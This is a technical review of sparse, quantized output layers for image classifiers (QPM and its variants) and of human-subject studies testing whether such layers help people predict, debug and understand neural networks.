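The selection in step 2 uses a grouped elastic net, with a share of 0.8 for the group Lasso. Each group contains one feature's weights to all the classes. Norrenbrock and colleagues changed the threshold rule so that only the features already selected, plus the remaining feature whose group has the largest norm, can have non-zero weights. They add each new feature that enters to the selection and repeat the process until they have 50, so the penalty determines which features they keep but not how many.

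Step 3 uses GLM-SAGA to fit an ordinary elastic net, with a penalty that applies to individual weights and is 99% Lasso. The researchers take a layer with at most ten features per class on average and delete its smallest weights until the average is five.

Retraining then recovers much of the lost accuracy. With 50 features, it raised accuracy from 81.7% to 84.0% on birds and from 44.8% to 72.8% on ImageNet. A version that could choose among all 2,048 features reached 76.7% on ImageNet, slightly above the dense network's 76.1%, but the dense network had not received the extra training.

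### Q-SENN rounds the weights

The SLDD-Model's weights can take any value, so a feature may have a large weight for one species and small weights for the others that use it. Such a feature can become a detector for that one species, which doesn't explain why the bird belongs to it. In *Q-SENN*, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) try to prevent this by giving all non-zero weights the same size. They keep the largest weights, again five per class on average, and replace each with $+\alpha$ or $-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the average size of the weights they kept. For example, weights of 0.9, −0.5 and 0.4 become 0.6, −0.6 and 0.6. They then retrain the features, compute a new layer for them, and repeat.

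They also tested the model without the rounding and without the repetition. The table includes accuracy on TravelingBirds, a version of the bird dataset in which the background indicates the species in the training images but not in the test images. "On/off features" are those whose values fall into exactly two clusters. "Alignment" measures how much feature values rise when some human-labelled attribute is present.

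| Model | Birds | TravelingBirds | On/off features | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 86.7% | 39.4% | 15% | 1.0 |
| Q-SENN | 85.9% | 67.3% | 80.4% | 2.2 |
| Q-SENN without rounding | 85.4% | 70.0% | 53.2% | 3.1 |
| Q-SENN without repetition | 85.9% | 63.9% | 90.4% | 1.7 |

Repetition makes the model rely less on backgrounds. According to the researchers, retraining makes features more general, so a link based on the background is no longer useful and the next round drops it. Rounding produces cleaner on/off features that respond to more separate places, but these features match human attributes less well, and accuracy on TravelingBirds falls by 2.7 points. The paper's description of the full model as combining the strengths of both changes understates these drawbacks.

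### QPM replaces the penalty with a quadratic program

Q-SENN still starts from a penalized layer, and its classes still use different numbers of features. Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *QPM*, choose the features and assign them to classes in a single optimization with exact limits. Every weight is 0 or 1. Let $s_j$ be 1 if the model keeps feature $j$, and $w_{cj}$ be 1 if class $c$ uses it. The program maximizes

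$$\sum_c \sum_j a_{cj}\, w_{cj}\, s_j \;-\; \sum_{j,k} r_{jk}\, s_j s_k \;+\; \sum_j b_j s_j$$

subject to

$$\sum_j s_j = 50, \qquad \sum_j w_{cj}\, s_j = 5 \ \text{ for every class } c,$$

and no two classes may have the same five features. The program is called quadratic because it multiplies pairs of unknowns. Its three terms reward different things:

- $a_{cj}$ is the correlation, over the training images, between feature $j$ and membership of class $c$.
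- $r_{jk}$ is high if features $j$ and $k$ correlate with the same classes, so the second term discourages duplicates.
- $b_j$ is high if feature $j$ responds to a small area of the image when it is active.

Suppose a class may use two of three features. Features 1 and 2 each have a correlation of 0.6 with the class but are duplicates, with $r_{12} = r_{21} = 1$. Feature 3 has a correlation of 0.5 and resembles neither. Ignoring the last term, features 1 and 2 together score $1.2 - 2 = -0.8$, while features 1 and 3 score 1.1. The program therefore selects feature 3 and only one of the duplicates, even though feature 3 has a weaker correlation with the class. Penalizing duplicates raised accuracy from 84.6% to 85.0% in the researchers' bird classification tests.

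The last term can also express other preferences. If an auditor finds that a model relies on backgrounds, a new $b_j$ can favour features near the centre of the image. Favouring central features improved accuracy on TravelingBirds.

The assignment that the researchers call optimal is optimal only for a simplified problem. The solver starts without the rules on equal counts and duplicates, then adds them for the classes that break them, considering only some of the features. The researchers spent three days per model on the unsimplified problem for birds. The objective improved by 0.5% and accuracy fell by 0.1 points, so the simplification does no practical harm.

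A class score in the finished model is the sum of five feature values, with no constant added. This makes classes easy to compare. In one ImageNet model, Rottweiler and Doberman share four of their five features and differ only in the one for the head. The model mistook a Doberman for a Rottweiler in a photograph where the head was not visible, a mistake that a reader could have predicted from the two feature lists.

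### Why retraining favours shared traits

After solving the program, the researchers freeze the assignments and retrain the features for 40 passes through the data. With 200 species, five features per species and 50 features, each feature belongs to 20 species on average. Let $\mathcal{Y}_j$ be the classes that use feature $j$, $p_c$ the predicted probability of class $c$, and $y$ the correct class. Because all the weights are 0 or 1, the slope of the usual classification loss with respect to the feature is

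$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_j} = \sum_{c \in \mathcal{Y}_j} p_c - \mathbf{1}[y \in \mathcal{Y}_j]$$

The slope is negative for a photograph of any of the 20 species, so training pushes the feature up, and positive for any other photograph, so training pushes it down. The feature adds the same amount to the scores of all 20 species, so it can't raise one species' score relative to the other 19. Often the easiest way for it to be high for all 20 is to respond to something they have in common, such as a bill shape.

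Using fewer features than classes is essential here, because with 2,048 features, each of the 200 species could have several of its own.

### Accuracy and interpretability against a Lasso-type layer

Norrenbrock and colleagues compared their models with an elastic net layer that was fitted to an ordinary network's features and also limited to an average of five features per class.

| Output layer | Features retrained | Birds | Cars | ImageNet | Total features used (birds) |
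|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | | 86.6% | 92.1% | 76.1% | 2,048 |
| Elastic net | No | 78.0% | 86.8% | 58.0% | 809 |
| SLDD-Model | Yes | 84.5% | 91.1% | 72.7% | 50 |
| Q-SENN | Yes | 84.7% | 91.5% | 74.3% | 50 |
| QPM | Yes | 85.1% | 91.8% | 74.2% | 50 |

QPM beats the elastic net layer by 16 points on ImageNet, but most of that lead does not come from replacing the penalty. The SLDD-Model selects its features with penalties, and after retraining it is only 1.5 points behind QPM on ImageNet and 0.6 on birds. Both models start from the same dense network and use the same retraining settings, so this gap is the fairer estimate of what the quadratic program adds. The gap widens when features are scarce, reaching 1.5 points on birds with only 20 features in total.

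The researchers also measured four properties of the features on birds:

- Diversity is high if a class's five features respond to different places.
- Contrast is high if each feature's values separate clearly into on and off.
- Generality is the share of a feature's activity that falls outside its strongest class.
- Class similarity checks whether the 25 pairs of species that people describe most alike also have similar weights.

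| Output layer | Diversity | Contrast | Generality | Class similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 57.7 | 74.4 | 98.0 | 34.0 |
| Elastic net | 55.4 | 74.0 | 97.8 | 2.5 |
| SLDD-Model | 88.2 | 87.2 | 96.2 | 29.2 |
| Q-SENN | 93.3 | 93.0 | 95.5 | 23.4 |
| QPM | 90.1 | 96.0 | 97.0 | 47.9 |

QPM's clearest gain is in class similarity. The elastic net selects from hundreds of features and can assign entirely different features to two nearly identical species. QPM's advantage is less consistent on ImageNet, where Q-SENN had higher diversity than QPM (82.0 against 64.1) and the SLDD-Model had higher contrast (93.4 against 89.3).

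These scores measure desirable properties of features, but not whether a person can say what a feature means. The dense layer has the highest generality in the table, although its features are the hardest to interpret.

### More comparable classes and frozen networks

Few pairs of classes in a QPM differ by a single feature, as Rottweiler and Doberman do. *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) adds a rule that creates more of these pairs. The rule selects the pairs of classes with the most similar correlations and requires the program to give the two classes in each pair all but one feature in common. By default, each class belongs to one such pair on average.

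This creates a problem for retraining. Suppose a model classifies a photograph of a bronzed cowbird, assigning a probability of 0.60 to the correct species, 0.39 to the similar shiny cowbird, and 0.01 to everything else. A feature that both cowbirds use has a slope of $0.99 - 1 = -0.01$. A feature that only the bronzed cowbird uses has a slope of $0.60 - 1 = -0.40$, which is forty times as strong. In the researchers' example, with typical values for the bird dataset, the ratio was about 4,000. Training then pushes the one distinguishing feature to respond to anything that identifies a bronzed cowbird, when it should respond only to the red eye.

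Their remedy is a second loss, the feature grounding loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{feat}} = -\frac{\text{average of the class's own features} - \text{average of all other features}}{\max f}$$

It pushes all the features of the correct class up equally and the others down. On birds, it raised alignment with human attributes from 3.0 to 3.8 and cut the share of non-zero feature values from 39.9% to 22.3%, while accuracy stayed at 85.3%. CHiQPM reached 75.3% on ImageNet, about a point more than QPM. Its class similarity on birds rose to 75.0, but this was to be expected because the new rule requires similar descriptions for similar classes.

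CHiQPM can also return a set of classes when its prediction is uncertain. If it detects a black bird but not the color of the eye, for example, it can return all the species that share the features it did detect, so a reader can explain why each species is in the set. The researchers set the size of these sets with conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out images to guarantee that the set contains the correct class at a chosen rate, called the coverage. For 88% coverage on birds, the sets had 1.22 species on average, close to the 1.16 of a standard method that ignores the features. For 95% coverage, they had 9.05 species on average, compared with 2.41 for the standard method.

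All these models retrain the whole network. In *DINO-QPM*, Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn (2026) instead use DINOv2, a large image model trained without labels, and leave it unchanged. A small trainable network converts DINOv2's description of each image patch into features, averages them over the patches, and passes them to a QPM output layer with 50 features and five per class. Classifiers built on DINOv2 usually rely on its summary of the whole image, but the researchers discard this summary because a reader could not trace it to a place in the picture. They report higher accuracy than a dense linear layer on DINOv2. In one model, Brewer's blackbird and the rusty blackbird share four features and differ in one for the beak, which birdwatchers also use to tell them apart.

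DINO-QPM brings back a Lasso-type penalty, but applies it to the absolute values of the features and their maps instead of the output layer's weights. This removes scattered responses to the background.

### Five features with more than five meanings

The slope formula rewards a feature for having high values on all its classes, even if the reason differs between classes. If a feature belongs to ten species of white seabird and ten of sparrow, it scores just as well by responding to either group as by responding to a trait that all twenty share. Researchers call features that respond to several different things polysemantic. On ImageNet, each QPM feature belongs to 100 classes on average, and Norrenbrock and colleagues doubt that a person could name one concept that matters equally to so many classes.

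Their MonoQPM splits the features of a finished QPM without retraining it. For each feature, it works as follows:

1. Take the training images of the feature's classes that the QPM classifies correctly.
2. Record how much of each channel in the network's earlier layers is active for each image.
3. Compress this record to one number per image, chosen to separate the classes.
4. Group the numbers into clusters, using a statistical criterion that accepts an extra cluster only if it improves the fit enough.
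5. Assign each class to the clusters that contain a substantial share of its images.

The classes that used one bird feature formed two clusters, white seabirds and sparrows, with the parakeet auklet in both. When MonoQPM classifies an image, it finds the highest-scoring class that uses the feature and stops counting the feature for classes outside that class's cluster. This lowers the scores of unlikely classes that had benefited from the feature by accident, and it never changes the top prediction.

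To test the splits, the researchers combined the bird dataset with a car dataset, for a total of 396 classes. Averaged over features, 62% of the pairs of classes that shared a feature came from the same dataset before the split. Afterwards, 100% did in all three types of network in the main comparison, although the method received no information about which classes were birds.

This result is weak evidence that the feature has two meanings. Birds and cars produce very different activity throughout a network, so clustering that activity would probably separate them even if the feature responded to something both have, such as a round, dark spot. The paper acknowledges this problem for another feature, whose images split into water birds and flycatchers, though it may simply respond to the eyes of both.

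The other test uses conformal prediction. If a feature gives points to unrelated classes, the prediction sets have to be larger. On ImageNet, MonoQPM reached 88% coverage with sets 66% as large as the original QPM's. These sets were built with Adaptive Prediction Sets, a method that reacts strongly to small scores for unlikely classes and tends to produce large sets. For CHiQPM on ImageNet, Adaptive Prediction Sets averaged 26.8 classes per set at 85% coverage, compared with 1.87 for the standard method. MonoQPM reduced an overall measure of inefficiency by 20% with Adaptive Prediction Sets, but by only 4% with the standard method.

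A simpler split groups a feature's classes by how similar their weights were in the original dense layer, without examining what the feature responds to. It also achieved most of the gain with Adaptive Prediction Sets, so some of the improvement comes from grouping similar classes, whatever the feature means. On ImageNet, however, it made the standard method's sets less efficient, while MonoQPM improved the sets from both methods.

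MonoQPM found an average of 2.6 clusters per feature on birds and 4.9 on ImageNet, so the 50 features amount to about 130 and 250 clusters to interpret. Each class still has a short list of features, but much of the benefit of having only 50 in total is lost.

### How fixed limits compare with penalties

A fixed limit gives researchers direct control over the number of features. A researcher who wants 50 features and five per class can set those numbers without searching a regularization path or deleting small weights afterwards.

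Fixed weights also avoid the Lasso's shrinkage, which makes weak features look even less important than they are. In a QPM, each feature contributes its full value. But weights of 0 and 1 can't show that the bill matters twice as much as the wing. If it does, the retrained features have to encode the difference in their values, which moves that information from the readable layer into the opaque part of the network.

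QPM also has no negative weights. Norrenbrock and colleagues give the example of a dataset where every bird species but one has a black beak. A single negative weight would describe the exception, but QPM may have to assign "black beak" to all the other species.

Computing cost depends on the dataset. The table gives minutes after the dense network is ready.

| Model | Birds: selecting and fitting | Birds: retraining | ImageNet: selecting and fitting | ImageNet: retraining |
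|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLDD-Model | 37 | 78 | 3,500 | 3,600 |
| Q-SENN | 103 | 137 | 900 | 6,300 |
| QPM | 210 | 78 | 660 | 3,600 |

The quadratic program is the slowest selection method on the bird images and the fastest on ImageNet, although Q-SENN's ImageNet time comes from a faster setting. The program doesn't grow with the dataset because it uses a table of correlations computed from the training images beforehand. Its solving time rises steeply with the total number of features, so it suits problems with few features.

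The models also differ in how evenly they spread features over classes. In the SLDD-Model and Q-SENN, classes have five features on average. The SLDD-Model repeatedly described ImageNet classes with one positive feature and one extremely negative one. In an experiment with QPM, requiring exactly five features per class instead of an average of five raised accuracy on birds from 84.3% to 85.1%, while the gain on cars was within the noise. Classes with few features also tended to make those features less general. However, with an exact count, the program must assign five features even to a class that has only three good ones, whereas a penalty would leave the other two out.

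### Does memory span justify five?

The usual reason for choosing five features per class is Miller's range of seven plus or minus two. Norrenbrock and colleagues choose the lower end so that everyone can follow.

Miller wrote about tasks such as telling tones apart or repeating a list of digits just after hearing it. Someone who reads an explanation has it on the screen, so they don't need to memorize it. Miller also counted in chunks, and the size of a chunk depends on what a person already knows. A birdwatcher may take in "typical gull" as one item, while a beginner needs five items.

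Even if the limit applied, it would be unclear what to count. Comparing Rottweiler with Doberman takes only the two features in which they differ, but explaining why a dog of some other breed is neither of them nor any of the 997 remaining classes takes many more. A feature with several meanings is also more than one item. At 2.6 clusters per feature, someone who wants to know everything that a bird class's five features respond to has about 13 things to learn.

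Accuracy results give better support for a limit of five features per class. When Norrenbrock and colleagues varied the SLDD-Model's features per class, accuracy barely changed until the average dropped below five. On TravelingBirds, Q-SENN even became more accurate with fewer features, because it could no longer learn all the misleading backgrounds. These results make five a sensible setting for these datasets, but they don't show how interpretable the models are to people. The Q-SENN paper states that measuring this requires experiments with people.

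## Whether people can predict and debug a network with a sparse output layer

Researchers who describe sparse output layers as easier to understand most often cite experiments by Wong and colleagues. Wong's team paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks, to predict what an image classifier would do and to recognize the patterns behind its mistakes. The team also used sparse layers to look for biases in language models.

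### Predicting which photograph scores highest

In each prediction task, Wong and colleagues chose an ImageNet class and showed workers five features that the output layer used for it, without naming the class. Each feature appeared as a synthetic picture (a feature visualization) with its weight on a scale from 0 to 100. The workers then chose which of three photographs best matched the pictures. The correct answer was the photograph to which the model assigned the highest probability for the class, regardless of what the photograph showed.

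| Tasks | Dense layer | Sparse layer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 35.61% | 63.02% |
| Correct photograph shows the class | 44.02% | 72.22% |
| Correct photograph shows another class | 30.64% | 57.33% |

Guessing would give 33.33%, so the dense layer's features hardly helped. With the sparse layer, workers did well even when the correct photograph showed something else, which means they were following the model and not just recognizing an object.

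The experiment covered 100 classes, with ten tasks per class for each layer and five workers per task. Each task's answer was a majority vote weighted by the workers' confidence, so the 63% is a result for groups of five, and a single worker may do worse.

The three photographs were also far apart in the model's ranking of ImageNet's 50,000 test images. One came from the top five for the class, one from roughly the 500th to the 1,000th place, and one from the 2,500th to the 5,000th. Comparing these photographs for one class is much easier than predicting which of 1,000 classes the model will choose, which would require considering the features of many classes.

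The percentages in the table imply that the correct photograph showed another class in about 62% of the tasks. That seems too high for photographs among the model's top five for a class, and the paper does not explain it.

### Five features out of 39 or out of 2,048

The sparse layer in this experiment used 39 features per class on average, so the five shown to workers were about an eighth of the total. The dense layer used 2,048, so five were about 0.2%. Wong and colleagues drew the five at random from features whose weights were more than 5% of the class's largest weight, a cutoff that probably excludes few of the features that matter. Workers who saw the dense layer's features may have failed because those five gave them little information about the model, even if the pictures were clear.

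The model itself does badly with so few features. Keeping only the ten largest weights per class reduced its accuracy from 61.23% to 28.99% with the dense layer, and from 59.99% to 45.82% with a sparse layer on the same network. The workers had only five features, which were not the most important ones.

A rough calculation shows that a gap as large as the one observed could arise even if the features of both layers were equally easy to understand. Suppose that a class's features contribute equally and independently to its score, that scores follow a bell curve, and that workers judge the five patterns perfectly. With photographs as far apart in the ranking as these, workers would choose correctly about 57% of the time after seeing five of 39 features, and about 36% of the time after seeing five of 2,048. The actual results were 63% and 36%. Real features are neither equal nor independent,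 so the calculation doesn't prove that the size of the sample caused the gap.

The result still has practical value, because someone with time to examine only five features learns more about a sparse layer than a dense one. But it is weak evidence that sparse layers select more meaningful features. Wong and colleagues suggest they do when they note that the sparse layer's features for "quill" include a feather-like texture and a glass bottle. They could have tested this by having a computer choose the photograph from the values of the same five features. If workers came closer to the computer's accuracy with the sparse layer than with the dense one, the sparse layer's features would be easier to understand.

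One could also object that nobody did the task without an explanation. Hase and Bansal introduced a baseline in which people see the same examples without explanations, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also tests people before and after they see explanations. The missing baseline matters little here because, without the features, workers would know nothing about the class and would have to guess, unless the correct photographs stood out for some other reason. The near-chance results for the dense layer suggest that they did not.

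### Which network the workers saw

The visualizations came from a robust network (one trained to withstand small malicious changes to its input). With the sparse layer from the prediction task, this network classified 57.65% of ImageNet images correctly, about 15 percentage points less than a standard network with a sparse layer. It also needed about twice as many features per class as the 20 or so that Wong and colleagues give for ImageNet in their main text. The 63% therefore comes from a model that is less accurate and uses more features per class than readers might assume.

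The workers would probably have done worse with the same kind of pictures from a standard network. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) found that feature visualizations were significantly more useful to people for a robust ResNet-50 than for a standard one.

Real photographs might have helped the participants more than synthetic pictures. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, 2020), people chose which of two images strongly activated part of a network. They were right 82% of the time after seeing synthetic pictures and 92% of the time after seeing photographs that strongly activated that part, compared with 50% by chance.

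Debugging also requires knowing what would happen if the image changed, and visualizations help less with that. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) asked people which of two image patches would change a unit's activation more if it were covered. They were right 68% of the time with visualizations and 60% without them.

### Tracing an error to one feature

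When a model misclassifies a photograph, a developer may want to know which feature misled it. Let $p$ be the predicted class and $l$ the correct one. Wong and colleagues give feature $i$ the score

$$\gamma_i = (w_{pi} - w_{li})\, f_i$$

which is the amount that the feature adds to the wrong class's lead. They set the feature with the highest score to zero and check whether the prediction changes to the correct class. According to their main text, this fixes over 30% of the sparse model's ImageNet errors. Their appendix gives 26%, or 5,673 photographs, for the robust network that they used in the experiment with people.

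Workers saw 1,330 of these photographs without being told either class. They saw two visualizations next to each photograph. One showed the feature that most favoured the correct class, and the other showed either the feature that had caused the error or, as a control, a random feature.

| Second visualization | Matches the photograph | Matches it better than the correct class's feature |
|---|---|---|
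| Feature behind the error | 70.70% | 60.12% |
| Random feature | 16.63% | 10.58% |

So workers could usually see in the photograph what the network had responded to. In one example, the misleading feature responded to red tips, which the network associated with maracas. Wong and colleagues suggest adding training photographs of maracas without red tips.

A random feature is a weak control. The feature behind an error has a high value in that photograph, so its visualization would probably match the photograph better than a random feature's would, even if the feature had not affected the prediction. Another strongly active feature from the same photograph would have been a stricter control. The experiment also had no dense layer for comparison, so it does not show that sparsity made the errors easier to understand.

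Fixing an error by removing one feature does not show that this feature alone caused it. If the wrong class leads by 0.1 and four features each add 0.5 to its lead, removing any of the four corrects the prediction. In some of the 26%, the wrong class may have led by only a small margin.

Setting a feature to zero corrects the prediction for only one photograph, and the model may need that feature for others. Oikarinen and colleagues tried a more lasting repair by changing the weights of their sparse concept model. The model had mistaken a hamper for a shopping basket, so they raised the weight of "made of rope or string" for hampers and lowered it by the same amount for shopping baskets. Five such edits raised ImageNet accuracy from 71.98% to 72.02%, a gain of about 20 photographs in 50,000. The edits affected only ten classes, and accuracy on those classes rose by four percentage points.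 An edit can also break correct predictions, so Oikarinen and colleagues recommend checking each one on held-out images.

The sparse layer can also help developers find recurring errors. Wong and colleagues found that the network confused two classes more often when the classes shared more features. For example, it often confused piers with suspension bridges, and a developer can look at their shared features to find out why.

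### Searching for misleading patterns

A classifier may recognize an object by its surroundings, such as a snorkel by the water around it. To find such patterns, Wong and colleagues looked for pairs of classes that shared a feature, this time in a standard ResNet-50. For each pair, they showed workers the three photographs from each class that activated the feature most strongly. The workers said whether all six photographs had a pattern in common, described it, and judged whether it was part of the object or its surroundings in each class.

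Using two classes should help isolate the pattern that activates a feature. Three photographs of snorkels might all show water, a mask and a face, but photographs of another class that activate the same feature are less likely to show all of these.

Workers found a common pattern in 20% more cases for the sparse layer than for the dense one. They attributed a smaller share of the sparse layer's patterns to the surroundings. However, the dense layer was again at a disadvantage because it gives every class a weight on every feature. Many of its 1,000 randomly chosen pairs may have shared a feature that mattered little to either class, so the photographs that activated the feature most strongly could have had little in common.

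Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, object that workers had to find the common pattern without seeing which part of each photograph activated the feature. Photographs from different classes can share several patterns, so workers might agree on one that the feature ignores. This is a fair criticism. Singla and Feizi also write that Wong and colleagues' approach cannot be used to analyse the failures of standard networks. That criticism applies to the experiment on errors, which used a robust network, but not to this search.

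In their own study, Singla and Feizi highlighted the relevant regions and did not make the output layer sparse. For each of 232 classes, they took the five features of a robust network that contributed most to the score on average. Workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features to be separate from the main object, and 93 classes had at least one such feature. People can therefore find misleading patterns in a dense layer by starting with the largest contributions. But five features account for little of what a dense layer computes, so the search may miss many other misleading patterns.

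### Identity words in toxicity classifiers

Wong and colleagues had their clearest debugging success with Toxic-BERT, a language model that labels comments as toxic or harmless. Earlier researchers had found that it treats mentions of identity groups as evidence of toxicity, but they needed labels for the groups mentioned in each comment to measure this bias. With a sparse layer, the bias appeared in the word clouds of the top features. Words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities made up 27% of the clouds for toxicity, compared with 7.5% of the clouds for the dense layer's top ten features.

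Debiased-BERT is a version trained to avoid this bias. In its sparse layer, identity words no longer counted much towards toxicity, but they made up 43% of the word clouds for features that indicate a harmless comment. The training seemed to reverse the bias instead of removing it.

To check this, Wong and colleagues took toxic sentences that the sparse model had labelled correctly and added the word "christianity" to the end. The sparse model then labelled 74.4% of the extended sentences as harmless, while the standard model, with its original dense layer, labelled 62.2% of them as harmless.

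They do not report what happens after adding a neutral word, such as "furniture". Any extra word might lower the toxicity score slightly, which can be enough to change the label. Scores below 0.5 count as harmless, and in their three printed examples the score fell from 0.51 or 0.52 to between 0.45 and 0.49. The 62.2% may also include sentences that the standard model already labelled as harmless without the added word. The word clouds and the test together make a reversed bias plausible, but testing a neutral word would show how much of the effect comes from identity.

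### Changing one word to reverse the sentiment

Wong and colleagues also tested whether word clouds can guide changes to a sentence. This test was automatic and involved no workers. For a film review that the model labels as positive, it works as follows:

1. Find the features that count towards the positive label because of some word in the review.
2. Pick one of these features and its word at random.
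3. Replace the word with a random one that pushes the same feature in the opposite direction.

For example, "something likable about the marquis" became "something irritating about the marquis", and the score for positive sentiment fell from 0.73 to 0.34. Such replacements reversed the label 73.1% of the time with the sparse layer and 52.2% with the dense layer.

Part of this difference is expected, since a randomly chosen feature matters more in a short sum than in a long one. The sparse layer's word clouds also separate positive from negative words more cleanly, so its replacements are more often real opposites. Replacing "likable" with "irritating" would probably change the label in any good sentiment classifier. The paper does not report whether the sparse layer's replacements also work on the original network with the dense layer.

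### Whether the findings hold for the original network

A developer who uses the sparse model only needs the findings to be true of that model. But many developers will want to keep the more accurate dense layer and use the sparse one as a guide to it. The two layers apply different weights to the same features, so each finding about the sparse layer may not hold for the original network and needs to be tested there.

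The "christianity" test is the best example, because Wong and colleagues used the sparse layer to identify a possible weakness and then looked for it in the standard model, where the effect was weaker. They also edited photographs to add patterns that workers had found. Adding a chain-link fence made the sparse model predict "ballplayer", and adding water made it predict "snorkel". Such edits consistently fooled the sparse model but only sometimes fooled the dense one. The paper gives no rates for either model.

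Findings about a robust network can also apply to a standard one. Singla and Feizi found that a feature for fingers helped their robust network recognize "band aid". Adding slight noise to the fingers in 65 photographs of that class lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy on those photographs by 41.54 percentage points. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023) found that misleading features from a robust ImageNet model also affected other classifiers.

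Finding no identity words in the sparse layer doesn't show that the original model ignores them, because its dense layer may still use features that the Lasso dropped.

### Later studies

As of 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the prediction experiment. In the closest follow-up, Oikarinen and colleagues showed workers two explanations of the same correct prediction and asked which was more reasonable. Each explanation listed the names of the five concepts or features that contributed most. They compared their sparse concept model with three alternatives on 350 images, with three workers judging each comparison.

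Workers preferred the sparse concept model's explanations to those of an ordinary network in 64.2% of ratings when the ordinary network had a dense layer, and in 65.2% when it had a sparse one. Making the ordinary network's layer sparse gave it no advantage. Workers also showed little preference between the sparse concept model and a version of it with a dense layer.

Oikarinen and colleagues had expected sparsity to help. They point out that the top five concepts are often similar in both versions, but account for 60–70% of the decision in the sparse one and only a few percent in the dense one. The workers saw only the concepts' names, so they couldn't notice this difference. This fits the idea that sparse layers did better in the prediction experiment because five features account for more of the model's decision, rather than because each feature is clearer. But workers who rate explanations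 may also overlook differences that would matter if they had to make predictions.

In a 2026 experiment closer to debugging, Panousis and Marcos showed 50 people the active concepts for 30 images each, with every concept's contribution, and asked whether the model had classified the image correctly. The number of active concepts was only moderately related to people's trust in a model, and people tended to trust the more accurate models less. Precision, the share of active concepts actually present in the image, predicted trust much better. The reported analysis covers average trust, not how often people were right, so it doesn't show whether they could detect errors.

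In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 participants named individual features and predicted where in an image each would respond. This took them 25 minutes on average, even with only two features. *ConSim* (2025) saves this time by using an automated predictor instead of people to guess a model's outputs from concept explanations. This makes it practical to compare many explanation methods, but the predictor may be able to use long lists of concepts that a person could not follow.

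## How the number of features affects human understanding

In Wong and colleagues' prediction task, workers saw five features per class whether the layer used 39 or 2,048. The result is therefore weak evidence about how people cope with longer lists. Other experiments varied the length, but mostly with models simpler than neural networks, such as a formula for apartment prices or a set of rules. Their results apply to sparse output layers only by analogy.

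These experiments measured whether people can predict the model's output, notice its mistakes, rely on it to the right degree, and make better decisions with it. Using fewer features can improve one of these outcomes without improving the others.

### Apartment prices from two or eight features

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) measured all four in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Participants recruited on Mechanical Turk estimated what apartments in one New York neighbourhood had sold for, with help from a linear model, which is a weighted sum like an output layer. One version of the model used only the number of bathrooms, at $350,000 each, and the floor area, at $1,000 per square foot. The other kept those two weights and added six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway.

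Half of the participants with a model saw its weights, and the other half saw only its predictions. With two versions of the model, this made four groups, and the first two experiments added a fifth group that worked without a model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. For the ordinary apartments, the researchers chose ones for which both versions predicted the same price after rounding, so any difference between the groups must come from how they saw the model, not its quality.

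In the first experiment, participants practised on 10 apartments and then saw 12 new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, which led the model to overestimate their prices.

| Experiment | Participants | What was different |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original New York prices |
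| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match typical US homes |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants estimated every price before they saw the model |
| 4 | 800 | Two-feature model only; some participants got a warning about unusual apartments |

### Predicting the output

In both experiments that tested this, participants predicted the model best when it had two features and visible weights. They did worst when it had eight features and visible weights, even worse than participants who saw no weights. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, but the result was the same in both experiments. Seeing the weights thus helped people predict the model only when the weighted sum was short enough to work out.

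A pilot for the third experiment suggests that people can also remember a sum this short. Participants estimated the price of each new apartment before seeing the model's prediction. Those who had seen the two weights gave estimates closer to the prediction than other participants did, probably because they had started to apply the weights themselves.

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) used photographs to test explanations with more terms. They trained a linear model with a Lasso penalty to reproduce a scene classifier's predictions from concepts that people had labelled, such as "bed" or "lamp". The resulting explanations have the same form as a sparse output layer, but they only approximate the classifier and are not part of it.

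Each of the 125 participants saw either explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, or ten example images per class and no concepts. For each of ten photographs, participants in the concept groups marked the concepts they could see. The page used their marks to calculate scores for four types of scene, and they then chose the type they thought the classifier had predicted.

| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Concepts recognized | Correct prediction |
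|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | | 60.0% |

"Concepts recognized" is the share of a photograph's concepts that participants marked. It fell as the list of concepts grew, perhaps because people hurried. They spent about 2.2 seconds per concept on the shortest list and 1.4 seconds on the longest.

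The last column barely changes with the number of concepts, but for the concept groups it doesn't show what people chose. Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated it by taking the scene with the highest score according to each participant's marks. They had picked photographs for which correct marks always gave the classifier's prediction, so perfect recognition would have scored 100%. The column therefore measures how often wrong marks changed which scene scored highest, not whether people understood the score better when it summed fewer concepts.

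### Where the limit of 32 concepts comes from

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts. They base this on the drop in recognition and on a second task, in which participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts. A bar chart showed how many of the classifier's predictions each explanation reproduced, so participants could weigh length against correctness. They chose 16 concepts most often (33% of choices), followed by 8 (28%) and 32 (21%). Only 6% of choices were for 64.

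Almost three quarters of the participants preferred 16 concepts or fewer, so it is safer to treat 32 as a length that most people already find too long than as a precise limit. Participants also couldn't choose a number between 32 and 64, and recognition fell more between 8 and 16 concepts than between 16 and 32. The label-free models of Oikarinen and colleagues use 25 to 35 features per class, which is close to 32.

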